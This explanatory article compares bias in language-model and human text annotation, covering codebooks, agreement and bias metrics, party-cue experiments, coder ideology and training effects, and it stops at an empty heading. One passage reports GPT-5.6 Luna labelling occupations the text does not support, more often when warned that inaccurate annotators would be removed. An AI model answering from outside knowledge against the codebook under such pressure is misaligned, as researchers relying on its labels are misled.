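# Bias in language-model labels for political and sensitive text, compared with bias in human coding

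## What does it mean for a label to be biased?

Text annotation, which social scientists also call coding, means sorting pieces of text into categories under written rules. A political scientist sorts sentences from party manifestos by the policy they propose, a human rights monitor sorts witness reports by type of violation, and a social media company sorts posts by whether they break its rules. The category a text receives is its label. Researchers then count the labels and compare the counts between parties, countries or years.

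For decades, experts, trained student assistants and crowd workers hired online did this work. Since about 2023, many projects have instead used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. When a prompt ends by asking for a category, the model's prediction serves as the label. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) warn in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that this label is the most probable continuation, which is not necessarily the correct one.

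People and models both make mistakes when they label text. These mistakes amount to bias when they are systematic rather than random. For example, a coder may be more likely to call a sentence hostile when it comes from a far-right party, or may overlook insults against one group more often than insults against another. To detect bias, a researcher needs something to compare the label with, and common comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same label.

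### From codebook to label

A label is right or wrong only under a particular codebook, the document that names the categories, defines each one and settles the borderline cases. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) reproduces an entry from a project on political violence in Pakistan. The entry defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a crowd that turns violent, provided neither side is a state force. If a crowd fights the police, the coder must choose "violent political demonstration" instead, a rule that coders couldn't infer from the ordinary meaning of "riot". Projects also define the same word differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or an issue, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest category.

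After the codebook is written, two or more people usually label the same sample of texts, and the researcher calculates how often they agree. Experts or a majority vote settle the disagreements to produce a set of reference labels. The researcher then turns the codebook into a prompt, runs the model on the sample and compares its labels with the reference labels. Fang and colleagues advise using separate portions of the reference labels to draft prompts, choose among them and run the final test. A prompt may perform best on one sample by luck, so only texts that weren't used to choose it give a fair estimate of its accuracy.

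Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. The coders were asked whether each statement conveyed a positive or negative stance on immigration and multiculturalism, or was neutral or unclear. The instructions gave acceptance of refugees as an example of a positive stance and demands for restrictive asylum laws as an example of a negative one. The human label was negative for a statement proposing that Austria assess every year how many immigrants it needs, and with what qualifications, and base migration on the result.

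Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same statements, question and examples to four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3. They ran each prompt in a fresh session so that no earlier statement could influence the answer. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero and repeated every run ten times. For the comparison with people, they used the majority label. The models labelled the needs assessment neutral.

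Vallejo Vera and Driggers suggest that the coders drew on their knowledge of Austrian politics, where the anti-immigration camp regularly talks about "how many" and "what kind" of immigrants. The coders may have understood the sentence better than the models did, or they may have read into it something that its wording does not contain. We can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

### Random and systematic error

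Random error varies from text to text without a pattern, as when a tired coder hits the wrong key or an ambiguous sentence gets one label on Monday and another on Tuesday. Systematic error departs from the intended meaning in a predictable way. Fang and colleagues give a small example in which a model scored students' study goals from 0 (vague) to 2 (specific). Its score differed from the expert's on seven of ten conversations, and was one point too high each time. In its written justifications, the model credited goals for being measurable and actionable as well as specific, which suggests why its scores were too high. After several rewrites of the prompt, agreement rose from 0.22 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

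In a statistical analysis, random error mostly weakens the relationships a researcher is looking for and makes real effects harder to detect. A larger sample makes up for part of this loss, but it does not reduce systematic error. Random error can also distort counts of rare things. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports describe torture, and a coder gets one report in ten wrong purely at random. The coder misses 5 of the 50 and wrongly adds 95 of the other 950, for a total of 140, nearly three times the true count.

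In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) tested whether models make the same errors or independent ones. They used 20 combinations of four GPT-4o-generation models and five prompts to label 2,459 YouTube replies that people had already coded for "rationality". Most combinations were about 85% accurate. The researchers also simulated 20 coders who made independent random errors at that rate. In the simulation, nearly every reply received the human label from at least 13 of the 20 coders, but only about 80% of replies did with the real models. The simulation that fitted best added random errors to the models' most common label, except on the easy fifth of replies where everyone agreed. This suggests that on the harder replies, the models agreed with one another more than with the people. A majority vote among several models would not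 remove these shared errors.

### Facts, human judgement and irrelevant details

Some labels can be checked against facts that don't depend on the text or anyone's opinion, such as which party issued a manifesto or whether a named person held office on a given date. A coder is biased on these labels if the labels depart from the known facts in a consistent direction. This is the firmest standard, but it covers little of what researchers want to measure, because there is no external record of whether a sentence is hostile.

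For hostility, stance or incivility, researchers rely on human judgement and call a model biased when its labels differ systematically from those of experts or of a human majority. That comparison measures how far the model and the humans differ, but it cannot by itself show which of them is biased, as the Austrian needs assessment illustrates. Agreement with human labels also does not prove that a model applies the codebook. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) shuffled the definitions in three political codebooks, so that the description of a march might appear under the name "rally". A model that followed the written definitions would have changed its labels to match. On news reports of US protests, Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed the new definition in 11% of cases and kept the original label in 56%. Additional training on human-labelled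 examples made two small models more likely to keep the original labels. A scrambled codebook is an artificial test, and both models are far weaker than those of late 2026, but the test can distinguish applying a rule from reproducing past labels, which an ordinary accuracy score cannot.

Researchers can also test for bias without knowing the correct label, by changing a detail that should not matter and checking whether the label changes. In the Austrian experiments, the sentence "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" also appeared as "We Greens stand for…" and with the names of three other parties. The added name is a party cue. If the codebook asks only what the sentence expresses, the cue should not change the label. The test's weakness is that someone has to decide which details are irrelevant, and a party's name can be a reasonable clue to what a vague sentence means.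 Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's results suggest that human coders use party names this way when a statement is ambiguous. A coder who labels everything neutral would also pass the test, even though those labels are useless.

A label can satisfy one of these standards and fail another. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, wrote short texts about people with famous names and asked three current models to label each person's occupation, age bracket and country from the text alone. One text reads "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden." It doesn't mention work, so the correct label for occupation under the codebook is "cannot determine", but GPT-5.6 Luna chose entertainment. That label is true of the singer, but the model did not give it when an invented name replaced hers in the same sentence.

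Across 995 public figures, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the figure's known occupation 17 percentage points more often when the text used the famous name than when it used an invented one. Of the labels it gave to famous names without support in the text, 98.6% were factually correct, so nearly all would have passed a check against an encyclopedia. Human coders who recognise the name might well make the same mistake, in which case comparing the model's labels with theirs would not reveal it either. When Wang and Song added a warning that experts would check the labels and that the project would remove inaccurate annotators, the gap for occupation grew to almost 26 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always returned "cannot determine" for all three attributes. When a text contradicted the known facts, for example by giving a famous name to a plumber in Winnipeg, all three models followed the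 text.

### Measuring agreement

An invented example shows how the usual scores work. A coder, human or machine, labels 200 posts as hostile to immigrants or not. Supporters of Party A wrote half of the posts, and supporters of Party B wrote the other half.

| | Party A | Party B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Hostile posts (reference label) | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Hostile posts the coder missed | 4 | 6 | 10 |
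| Other posts the coder called hostile | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Total the coder called hostile | 48 | 18 | 66 |

Accuracy is the share of labels that match the reference, here 174 of 200, or 87%. It overstates how well a coder performs when a category is rare, because a coder who labels everything "no" is then mostly correct.

The F1 score looks at one category at a time and counts both the cases a coder missed and the cases it wrongly added:

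$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct hits}}{2 \times \text{correct hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

F1 is 100/126, or 0.79, for "hostile" and 0.91 for "not hostile". Macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.85, and it gives a rare category as much weight as a common one. It can differ greatly from accuracy. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) code interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts for 19 themes, many of them rare. Its accuracy was 0.91, but its average F1 on the themes was 0.41.

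Cohen's kappa compares two coders and discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement (0.87) and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random but kept the same total for each label (0.57), so kappa is 0.70. Krippendorff's alpha is based on the same idea and equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It also works with more than two coders, missing labels and ordered scales. In the example, alpha is also 0.70.

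Many projects would accept a coder with these scores. But none of the formulas includes who wrote a post, so a coder can earn these scores and still be biased against one party's supporters. Higher scores do not guarantee a smaller bias either. For the rationality labels, Stolwijk and colleagues compared replies to satire with replies to other videos, and found that the model-and-prompt pairings with better F1 scores produced results further from the human result.

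### Four measures of bias

The simplest measure is the excess of a category over its true share:

$$\text{excess} = \frac{\text{false alarms} - \text{misses}}{\text{number of texts}}$$

The invented coder called 33% of posts hostile when 30% were, an excess of 3 percentage points. In the formula, false alarms and misses cancel, so a coder can get the total right while mislabelling many individual posts. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) found this with Zephyr, a small open model, on a set of tweets of which 43.0% were hate speech. Zephyr labelled exactly that share as hate speech, but it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and flagged 24% of the harmless ones. An excess that differs between categories also distorts comparisons between them. In the Rohingya interviews, experts found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while ChatGPT found them about 3 times as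 often.

The group error gap separates the two kinds of mistake and compares them between groups:

$$\text{false positive gap} = \Pr(\text{flagged} \mid \text{not hostile}, A) - \Pr(\text{flagged} \mid \text{not hostile}, B)$$

$$\text{false negative gap} = \Pr(\text{missed} \mid \text{hostile}, A) - \Pr(\text{missed} \mid \text{hostile}, B)$$

The invented coder wrongly flagged 12 of the 60 harmless posts from Party A (20%) and 4 of the 80 from Party B (5%), a gap of 15 points. It missed 4 of the 40 hostile posts from Party A (10%) and 6 of the 20 from Party B (30%), a gap of 20 points in the other direction. Both gaps work against Party A's supporters, because their harmless posts are wrongly flagged more often and their hostile posts are missed less often. The overall excess of 3 points does not reveal either gap. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised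 Learning*, call the condition in which both gaps are zero "equalized odds".

A difference in how often two groups receive a label does not by itself show bias, because the true rates may differ. The coder called 48% of Party A's posts hostile and 18% of Party B's, a difference of 30 points. But the reference labels put the true rates at 40% and 20%, so a coder who made no mistakes would still show a difference of 20 points. To call 30% of each party's posts hostile, a coder would have to miss at least 10 hostile posts in every 100 from Party A and wrongly label at least 10 harmless posts in every 100 from Party B. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity, the requirement that groups receive a label at equal rates, because it rules out perfectly accurate labels when the true rates differ.

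Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election and found that the platform had suspended conservative users substantially more often. Those users also shared more misinformation, which could explain the suspensions without any bias in the rules, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Social media users actions rather than biased policies could drive differences*. Unequal suspension rates alone therefore neither establish bias nor rule it out. Settling the question requires error rates, which depend on a reference label that both sides accept, and in politics the two sides often disagree about what that label should be.

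The flip rate applies where the researcher can edit the text. It is the share of texts whose label changes when one irrelevant detail changes:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{texts whose label changes after the swap}}{\text{texts tested}}$$

Suppose the researcher attaches first one party's name and then the other's to each of the 200 posts, and 18 labels change, a flip rate of 9%. Some of those labels might have changed anyway, because models can give different outputs for identical inputs. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency-room triage, swapped the patient's gender and first name while holding symptoms, vital signs and medical history constant. It also measured a baseline by running 500 unchanged cases twice through Gemini 3 Flash. If 4 of the 200 posts change on a plain rerun, the baseline is 2%, which leaves about 7 points for the party name. The researcher also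 needs to record the direction of the flips, because 18 changes against the same party are a bias, but an even split may only be instability.

The choice of texts can change the result. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports higher flip rates on cases built from real US criminal records than on invented ones, but it compares GPT-5.2 alone with an average over eleven models.

Regression handles several features at once. Score each error as +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 for a correct label, and estimate

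$$\text{error}_i = a + b \cdot \text{PartyA}_i + c \cdot \text{other features}_i + u_i$$

where $u_i$ is whatever the features leave unexplained. With party as the only feature, $b$ is the difference between the two average errors: +0.08 for Party A (12 false alarms minus 4 misses, over 100 posts) and −0.02 for Party B, so $b$ is 0.10. Those 10 points are exactly the amount by which the coder's labels exaggerate the true difference between the parties. The standard error is about 0.05, so 200 posts are barely enough to tell this bias from chance. Because misses and false alarms cancel here too, it is wise to run the regression on each kind of error separately.

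Ashwin and colleagues define bias this way, as errors that are not random with respect to the speaker's characteristics. They regressed each model's errors on refugee status, sex, education, income and other features of the interviewed parents, then used an F-test to check whether the features together predicted the errors better than chance. They did for many of the 19 themes when the labels came from ChatGPT or two versions of Llama 2, but for only one when the labels came from small classifiers trained on the team's own expert labels. Vallejo Vera and Driggers needed no reference labels for their regression because every statement appeared with every party cue. They could regress the label itself on the cue, comparing each statement's labels across cues.

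### Opinions and labels

Much of the public argument about political bias in AI concerns the opinions a chatbot gives when asked, rather than the labels it assigns to text. When researchers give models political questionnaires, the answers are usually left of centre. Stolwijk and colleagues note that criticism of model bias has focused mainly on conversations and survey answers of this sort. Labelling is a different task, so it is only a guess that a model whose questionnaire answers favour open borders would label restrictive statements as hostile.

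The political opinions a model expresses do not carry over reliably from one set of questions to another. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and found that they agreed most with left-wing members of parliament and steadily less with those further right. But when nine leading models were asked to vote on 48 Swiss referenda, they agreed most with two parties of the centre and centre-right.

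Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested both the opinions and the labels of eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They prompted the models to respond as a person with a stated identity, or persona. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, a questionnaire that runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right), the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored −2.7 with no persona, +6.9 as a believer in laissez-faire and −7.4 as a Marxist. Political personas had far less effect when the models were detecting hate speech. The standard deviation attributable to ideology was at most 0.14 on a probability scale from 0 to 1, and close to zero in some models. Performance varied more with the size of the model and the group under attack than with ideology. But the effect of ideology was statistically detectable in all eight models, and a shift of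 that size can change the label of a borderline post. A questionnaire score does not show which posts would change label, or whether they belong mostly to one side.

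## How biased are human coders?

When a model is evaluated against human labels, any bias in those labels affects the result. Experiments have traced human bias mainly to what coders know about a text's author and what they believe about its subject. The size of the bias varies widely between tasks. In one long-running human rights project, researchers looked for a particular kind of coder bias and found hardly any.

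### When coders know the party

Political scientists have long worried that coders' expectations of a party affect how they interpret its manifesto. Vallejo Vera and Driggers list Laver and Garry (2000) among the studies in which party cues affected coding decisions. In *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016) give the example of a promise to make the public sector more efficient, which may sound like a plan for spending cuts from a right-wing party but for better services from a left-wing one. Benoit and colleagues had coders label the same British manifesto sentences with and without knowing which party wrote them, and found a slight bias. For example, coders tended to place Conservative sentences further to the right when they knew the party.

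That test always used the true party name. In their Austrian experiment, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer instead assigned party names at random, so any average difference between parties had to come from the name itself. They took their 200 immigration statements from manifestos published between 1986 and 2013 and removed every party label and every reference to neighbouring sentences. Each of the ten coders then saw each statement either without a party name or with one of four: the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party or the radical-right Freedom Party.

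The 2,000 labels range from negative through neutral to positive, and an ordered logistic regression estimates how much each name shifts the label along that scale. The coefficients below come from Vallejo Vera and Driggers, who re-estimated the effects on human coders before repeating the experiment with models. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the name multiplies the odds of a more positive label, compared with the same statement without a name. The last column gives the approximate 95% range for that factor.

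| Name added | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 0.96 | 2.6 | 1.8 to 3.9 |
| Social Democrats | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.67 to 1.5 |
| People's Party | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.68 to 1.5 |
| Freedom Party | −0.75 | 0.47 | 0.32 to 0.70 |

If a statement has a 50% chance of a positive label when no party is named, naming the Greens raises the chance to 72% and naming the Freedom Party lowers it to 32%. The two centrist parties' names had no detectable effect, but the uncertainty ranges are wide enough to allow a shift of about ten points in either direction for such a statement. Ten coders are a small group, and others might rely on party names more or less.

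One of the 200 statements, "Immigration will be clearly regulated", could mean that immigration will be made easier or that it will be restricted. The estimates in Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's online appendix only partly support the idea that coders rely on party names mainly for ambiguous statements like this one. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer sorted the statements into clearly negative, ambiguous and clearly positive groups, and tested whether the names had different effects in each. None of the differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimated effect of the Greens' name, relative to the Social Democrats', was about twice as large for clearly negative statements as for ambiguous ones. The coders may therefore have used party names even where the wording was clear.

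### Coders' own beliefs

Coders' own politics can also affect their labels. *Whose truth is it anyway* reports an experiment in the Netherlands, with a close replication in the United States, in which coders' ideology and political knowledge could affect how they judged political stances. Webb Williams and colleagues (2023), in *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue*, argue that projects should record coders' demographic characteristics for every task. Vallejo Vera and Driggers describe that paper as a wide-ranging meta-analysis that found effects of partisanship, gender and other characteristics in both objective and subjective tasks. If so, researchers can't assume that labels will be unbiased because the question is factual.

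Liberal and conservative coders can disagree without either being wrong. *Whose truth is it anyway* warns against treating all disagreement as bias, because some texts support more than one reasonable reading. This is especially true of offensive language, where the label depends partly on how a reader reacts.

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, ran two studies in the United States. In the first, 641 online workers rated how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, five contained harmless swearing, and five were written in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The workers also answered questions about their politics and attitudes. One scale measured what the researchers call racist beliefs, meaning denial of racial inequality or resentment towards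 racial minorities.

Workers who scored higher on that scale rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, so the scale accounts for about a third of the variation between workers' average ratings. Conservatives also gave these posts lower racism ratings than liberals did (−0.44), while people who saw hate speech as harmful gave higher ones (0.53). The workers' race mattered much less. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black workers gave the posts an average of 3.85 and white workers 3.59. If a project turned such ratings into yes-or-no labels, the choice of cutoff could hide or magnify these differences.

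The links were far weaker for the posts in African American English. Workers who scored higher on racist beliefs tended to rate these posts as slightly more racist, with a correlation of 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. No belief or identity predicted how offensive workers found these posts, and Black and white workers did not differ reliably.

The second study was more like an ordinary labelling project. Sap and colleagues had 173 workers rate 571 posts, with six workers per post. This time conservatives rated the posts written in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. But many of those posts contained swearing or slurs, and conservatives in the first study had found ordinary swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.17). The gap may therefore reflect profanity as well as dialect. The gap was widest for racism ratings of posts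 containing a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed as a friendly term.

Conservative workers were more lenient than liberal workers towards some kinds of post and stricter towards others, so replacing one group with the other might barely change the total number of posts labelled offensive.

These results reflect readers' perceptions more than their use of a codebook, because Sap and colleagues deliberately didn't define offensive or racist language. A detailed definition might have narrowed the differences, but definitions don't always remove them. Earlier researchers had found bias against African American English in some datasets whose coders did have definitions. The studies also measured beliefs without changing them, so other differences between the groups, such as age or experience online, could explain part of the pattern.

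Biased human ratings may also carry over into software that learns from them. Sap and colleagues compared their workers' ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used program for detecting toxic comments. On anti-Black posts, the program's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of workers high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with the ratings of workers low in racist beliefs (0.17), though the difference in this pilot analysis fell just short of statistical significance. Companies hire people to help train such systems, or to make decisions that the systems handle badly. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues (2023) warn that this risks systematic bias, and that even experienced moderators find subjective content hard to label.

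### Human rights scores: reporting and coding

Bias can also enter a dataset before any coder reads a text. The Political Terror Scale, which researchers use to compare how governments treat people, rates each country from 1 (good conditions) to 5 (systemic and pervasive abuse). Monitors at the US State Department, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch collect evidence of torture, political imprisonment, killings and other abuses, and write annual country reports. Academic coders then score each organisation's reports separately.

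The two stages matter because average scores have stagnated for decades, even though poverty has fallen and democracy has spread. Some scholars suspect that changes in measurement explain this apparent lack of progress. Monitors now have larger budgets and better information, so they find more abuse. They also count practices that earlier monitors might have ignored, such as forms of torture that leave few marks. Alternatively, coders might have become stricter and given worse scores for the same evidence.

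To look for such a change, researchers trained 29 text classifiers on reports and scores from successive ten-year periods, from 1977–86 to 2002–11. Each classifier then predicted the scores for 2012–16. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30% as the training period moved closer to the present, which should not have happened if the relationship between the reports and the scores had stayed the same. The earliest classifiers predicted better human rights conditions than the coders had recorded. In a related index with separate scores for each type of abuse, the change was concentrated in torture and political imprisonment, with little change in the scores for killings and disappearances.

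The classifiers could show that something had changed, but not whether it was the reports or the coders. So the researchers ran an experiment with the scale's own coders in 2016. The coders received the new State Department reports on 2015 and about 200 old ones on 2005, which an earlier team had scored in 2006. The researchers removed dates and other clues to the year from all the reports. The coders knew they were in an experiment, but not what it was testing.

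More than two thirds of the old reports received the same score as in 2006. Of the rest, 38 received a lower score and 21 a higher one, so the newer coders were, if anything, slightly more lenient. The difference between the two averages was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the bias most likely arose when monitors wrote the reports.

There is strong evidence that coders did not become harsher over that decade, but weaker evidence that their standards did not change at all. The researchers' test treated the two sets of scores as separate samples, although both covered the same reports. Comparing the scores report by report is more sensitive, and it shows that 38 scores fell and 21 rose. If each change had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. Still, 17 more decreases than increases among some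 200 reports is a small shift.

This was a good result for human coding, but the experiment tested only for change over time. If coders in both 2006 and 2016 had been too lenient towards the same allied governments, their scores would have matched and the experiment would have missed the bias. Accurate coding also cannot correct for anything the monitors left out of the reports or added to them. A model that replaced the coders would have the same problem, because it would read the same reports.

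### What safeguards can and cannot do

The scale's coders have worked under the same rules since the early 1980s. Three randomly chosen people score each report, so that nobody is responsible for a whole region or for all the worst cases. If they disagree, further rounds of coding settle the score. Other well-known datasets have fewer protections. The Manifesto Project has covered nearly 4,000 election manifestos from more than 50 countries. Its coders are country specialists who sort each sentence into one of 56 categories. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012), in *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*, point out that nearly all of these manifestos had only one coder, who read each of them once. With one coder per manifesto, a researcher has nothing to check that person's habits against.

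Hiding the author's name is the most direct protection against party cues. After finding that names affected their coders, Benoit and colleagues withheld them from everyone who worked on their main project. They also showed the sentences in random order, so that a coder could not follow one party's argument through a whole manifesto. They included the two sentences before and after each one to replace some of the context the name would have given. When experts coded the manifestos in both the original and random order, the two sets of party positions correlated at 0.98, so the change of order made little difference.

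But even when the name is hidden, coders can still guess the author from the argument, or recognise a familiar argument, as the Austrian coders may have done with the annual needs assessment. Hiding the name also removes a useful clue when the codebook asks what a party meant.

Using several coders reduces random error. Benoit and colleagues collected about 215,000 judgements of 18,263 sentences from 1,488 crowd workers in 49 countries, and more than 123,000 judgements from experts. On the manifestos from 1987 and 1997, all six experts agreed on whether a sentence concerned economic policy, social policy or neither for only about 35% of sentences. Yet these disagreements largely averaged out over a whole manifesto, and the crowd's estimates of party positions closely matched the experts'. About five crowd judgements per sentence were enough for documents of around 1,000 sentences, but a project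 that needs an accurate label for every sentence would need more.

Averaging works only if the coders do not lean in the same direction, as Benoit and colleagues state. Suppose 70% of liberals and 30% of conservatives would call a post offensive. In a pool with two liberals for every conservative, about 57% of coders would call it offensive. A majority of five coders from that pool would call it offensive about 62% of the time, and a majority of 101 coders about 91% of the time. In a pool with two conservatives for every liberal, a majority of 101 coders would label it not offensive about 91% of the time, so adding coders makes the label more stable, but which label they settle on depends on who is in the pool.

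A statistical model can correct for some individual leanings. Benoit and colleagues assumed that coder $i$ perceives sentence $j$ as having the position

$$\mu_{ij} = \chi_i(\theta_j + \psi_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the sentence's position from left to right, $\psi_i$ is the coder's tendency to see sentences as more right-wing than they are, and $\chi_i$ is how strongly the coder responds to differences between sentences. Because many coders label the same sentences, the model can detect that one of them consistently places sentences further right than the others do. It cannot detect a tendency they all share. If every $\psi_i$ rises by one unit and every $\theta_j$ falls by one unit, the predicted labels are exactly the same, so the labels alone cannot distinguish right-wing sentences from coders who all see sentences as right-wing. In this project the correction made little difference anyway: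 its estimates of the manifestos' positions correlated with simple averages at 0.96 for economic policy and 0.97 for social policy.

Projects also test their coders. Benoit and colleagues required crowd workers to label eight of ten trial sentences correctly before they could begin, and removed anyone whose accuracy on hidden test sentences later fell below 80%. This kept out careless workers and those submitting random answers. However, the correct answers were labels on which the experts had agreed unanimously, so the tests also favoured workers who thought like the experts. The study found no systematic difference between the crowd's and the experts' scores for individual sentences, but that comparison could not have revealed a bias both groups shared.

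Adjudication has a similar limit, because it begins only when coders disagree. If all three of the Political Terror Scale's coders underrate the same kind of abuse, their scores match and nobody reviews the report. Casas and Williams (2022) observe in *Labeler Characteristics Bias* that researchers often proceed to their analysis once they find inter-coder agreement satisfactory, even though the coders' gender or ideology may have shaped the labels.

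A project can find a shared bias only if its coders differ in relevant ways and it records who gave each label. In their second study, Sap and colleagues had two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black workers rate each post. They recommend that researchers publish information about coders' attitudes and identities with the data, and keep the spread of ratings instead of reducing it to a majority vote. Users of the data can then see where the groups disagree, but a platform that must remove a post or leave it up still has to decide whose judgement counts.

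## How does a model's training shape the labels it gives?

Training influences a language model's labels, much as beliefs and political knowledge influence a human coder's. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in web pages, books and other writing. Developers then train this base model on sample requests with good answers (instruction tuning) and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better (preference training). Some of this material is used for safety training, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests and avoid offensive language. Finally, the researcher prompts the trained model for a label.

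Any of these steps could push labels in one direction. Experiments have isolated the effects of partisan text, training on labelled examples and the prompt. The effects of preference ratings and safety training are much less certain, because researchers have mostly compared finished models that differ in several ways at once.

### Associations learned from text

Pretraining teaches a model which words and ideas tend to occur together. If a party's name often appears in articles about xenophobia, the model may lean towards a hostile label for a harmless sentence that contains the name. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a pattern in one model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given one tweet from each party, the pattern can be used to tell which is which about 94% of the time. Strengthening or removing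 the pattern while the model was writing changed the political stance of its output, though Tam did not test whether it also changed the model's labels.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training documents of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. On average, only 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. The two language models that classified the documents may have understated this imbalance, because on a test set of news articles they recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

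Ceron and colleagues then compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues with each model's answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. The average correlation was 0.88, but each correlation rests on only eight points, which weakens the evidence. The pretraining collections also resembled one another so closely (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model's answers would probably match a collection it wasn't trained on nearly as well as its own. Finally, the models were giving opinions, and the result may not hold for labels.

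In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on how political text in pretraining affects the labels a model gives. They made four partisan versions of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, by continuing its pretraining on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums or right-leaning Reddit forums. They took the news from established outlets to test whether ordinary political writing could bias a model, and filtered out text that looked hateful to avoid creating a hateful model. They then trained every version on the same human-labelled examples of hate speech and misinformation. Only the partisan text differed, so it is the likely cause of any difference in labels larger than the normal variation between training runs.

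Overall accuracy hardly changed for hate speech. F1, on a scale of 100, ranged from 80.2 for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit to 81.8 for left-leaning Reddit, against 81.2 for the original model. The differences were larger for misinformation, where right-leaning Reddit lowered F1 from 88.4 to 85.1. The scores for hate speech against particular groups show more of a political pattern:

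| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

Both left-leaning versions did better on hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and both right-leaning versions did better on hate speech against white people. Feng and colleagues say the right-leaning versions also did better on hate speech against men, but one of them had the best score and the other had the worst. Most of the gaps are below two points. The smallest gaps mean little, because the overall F1 scores have margins of up to 0.6 points and scores for single groups are probably less precise.

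When labelling misinformation, the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*. The right-leaning versions did the opposite. For example, both left-leaning versions accepted a false claim about water prices by Bernie Sanders, the left-wing US senator, while both right-leaning versions identified it as false. The results were reversed for a false claim about crime by Donald Trump.

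The experiment established that training on partisan text can bias labels, but we can infer little from its results about the size of the effect in a current model. RoBERTa learned each task from tens of thousands of human-labelled examples, whereas researchers now usually give a model only instructions. Feng and colleagues also concentrated the partisan text at the end of pretraining, while developers of general-purpose models mix political writing of all kinds with other text.

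Later studies have used prompts rather than new training to change a model's politics. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found a similar partisan pattern in two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which detected more of the hate speech against their persona's own side, left or right. Debevc and colleagues tested Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 on hate speech against the same ten groups as Feng and colleagues, but found no simple link between a model's politics and the groups it handles well. Without a persona, the larger models leaned left on the Political Compass, so they should have done best on hate speech against minorities if the RoBERTa pattern held in general.

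Debevc and colleagues found that eight models recognized hatred of some groups better than hatred of others. They measured how often a model gave a hateful post a higher score than a harmless one, where guessing would give 0.50. The average was 0.69 for posts about LGBTQ+ people and 0.67 for Christians, but 0.59 for Muslims, 0.58 for Black people and 0.57 for women. Hatred of some groups may take more obvious forms, which may explain part of the difference.

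### Instruction tuning and preference ratings

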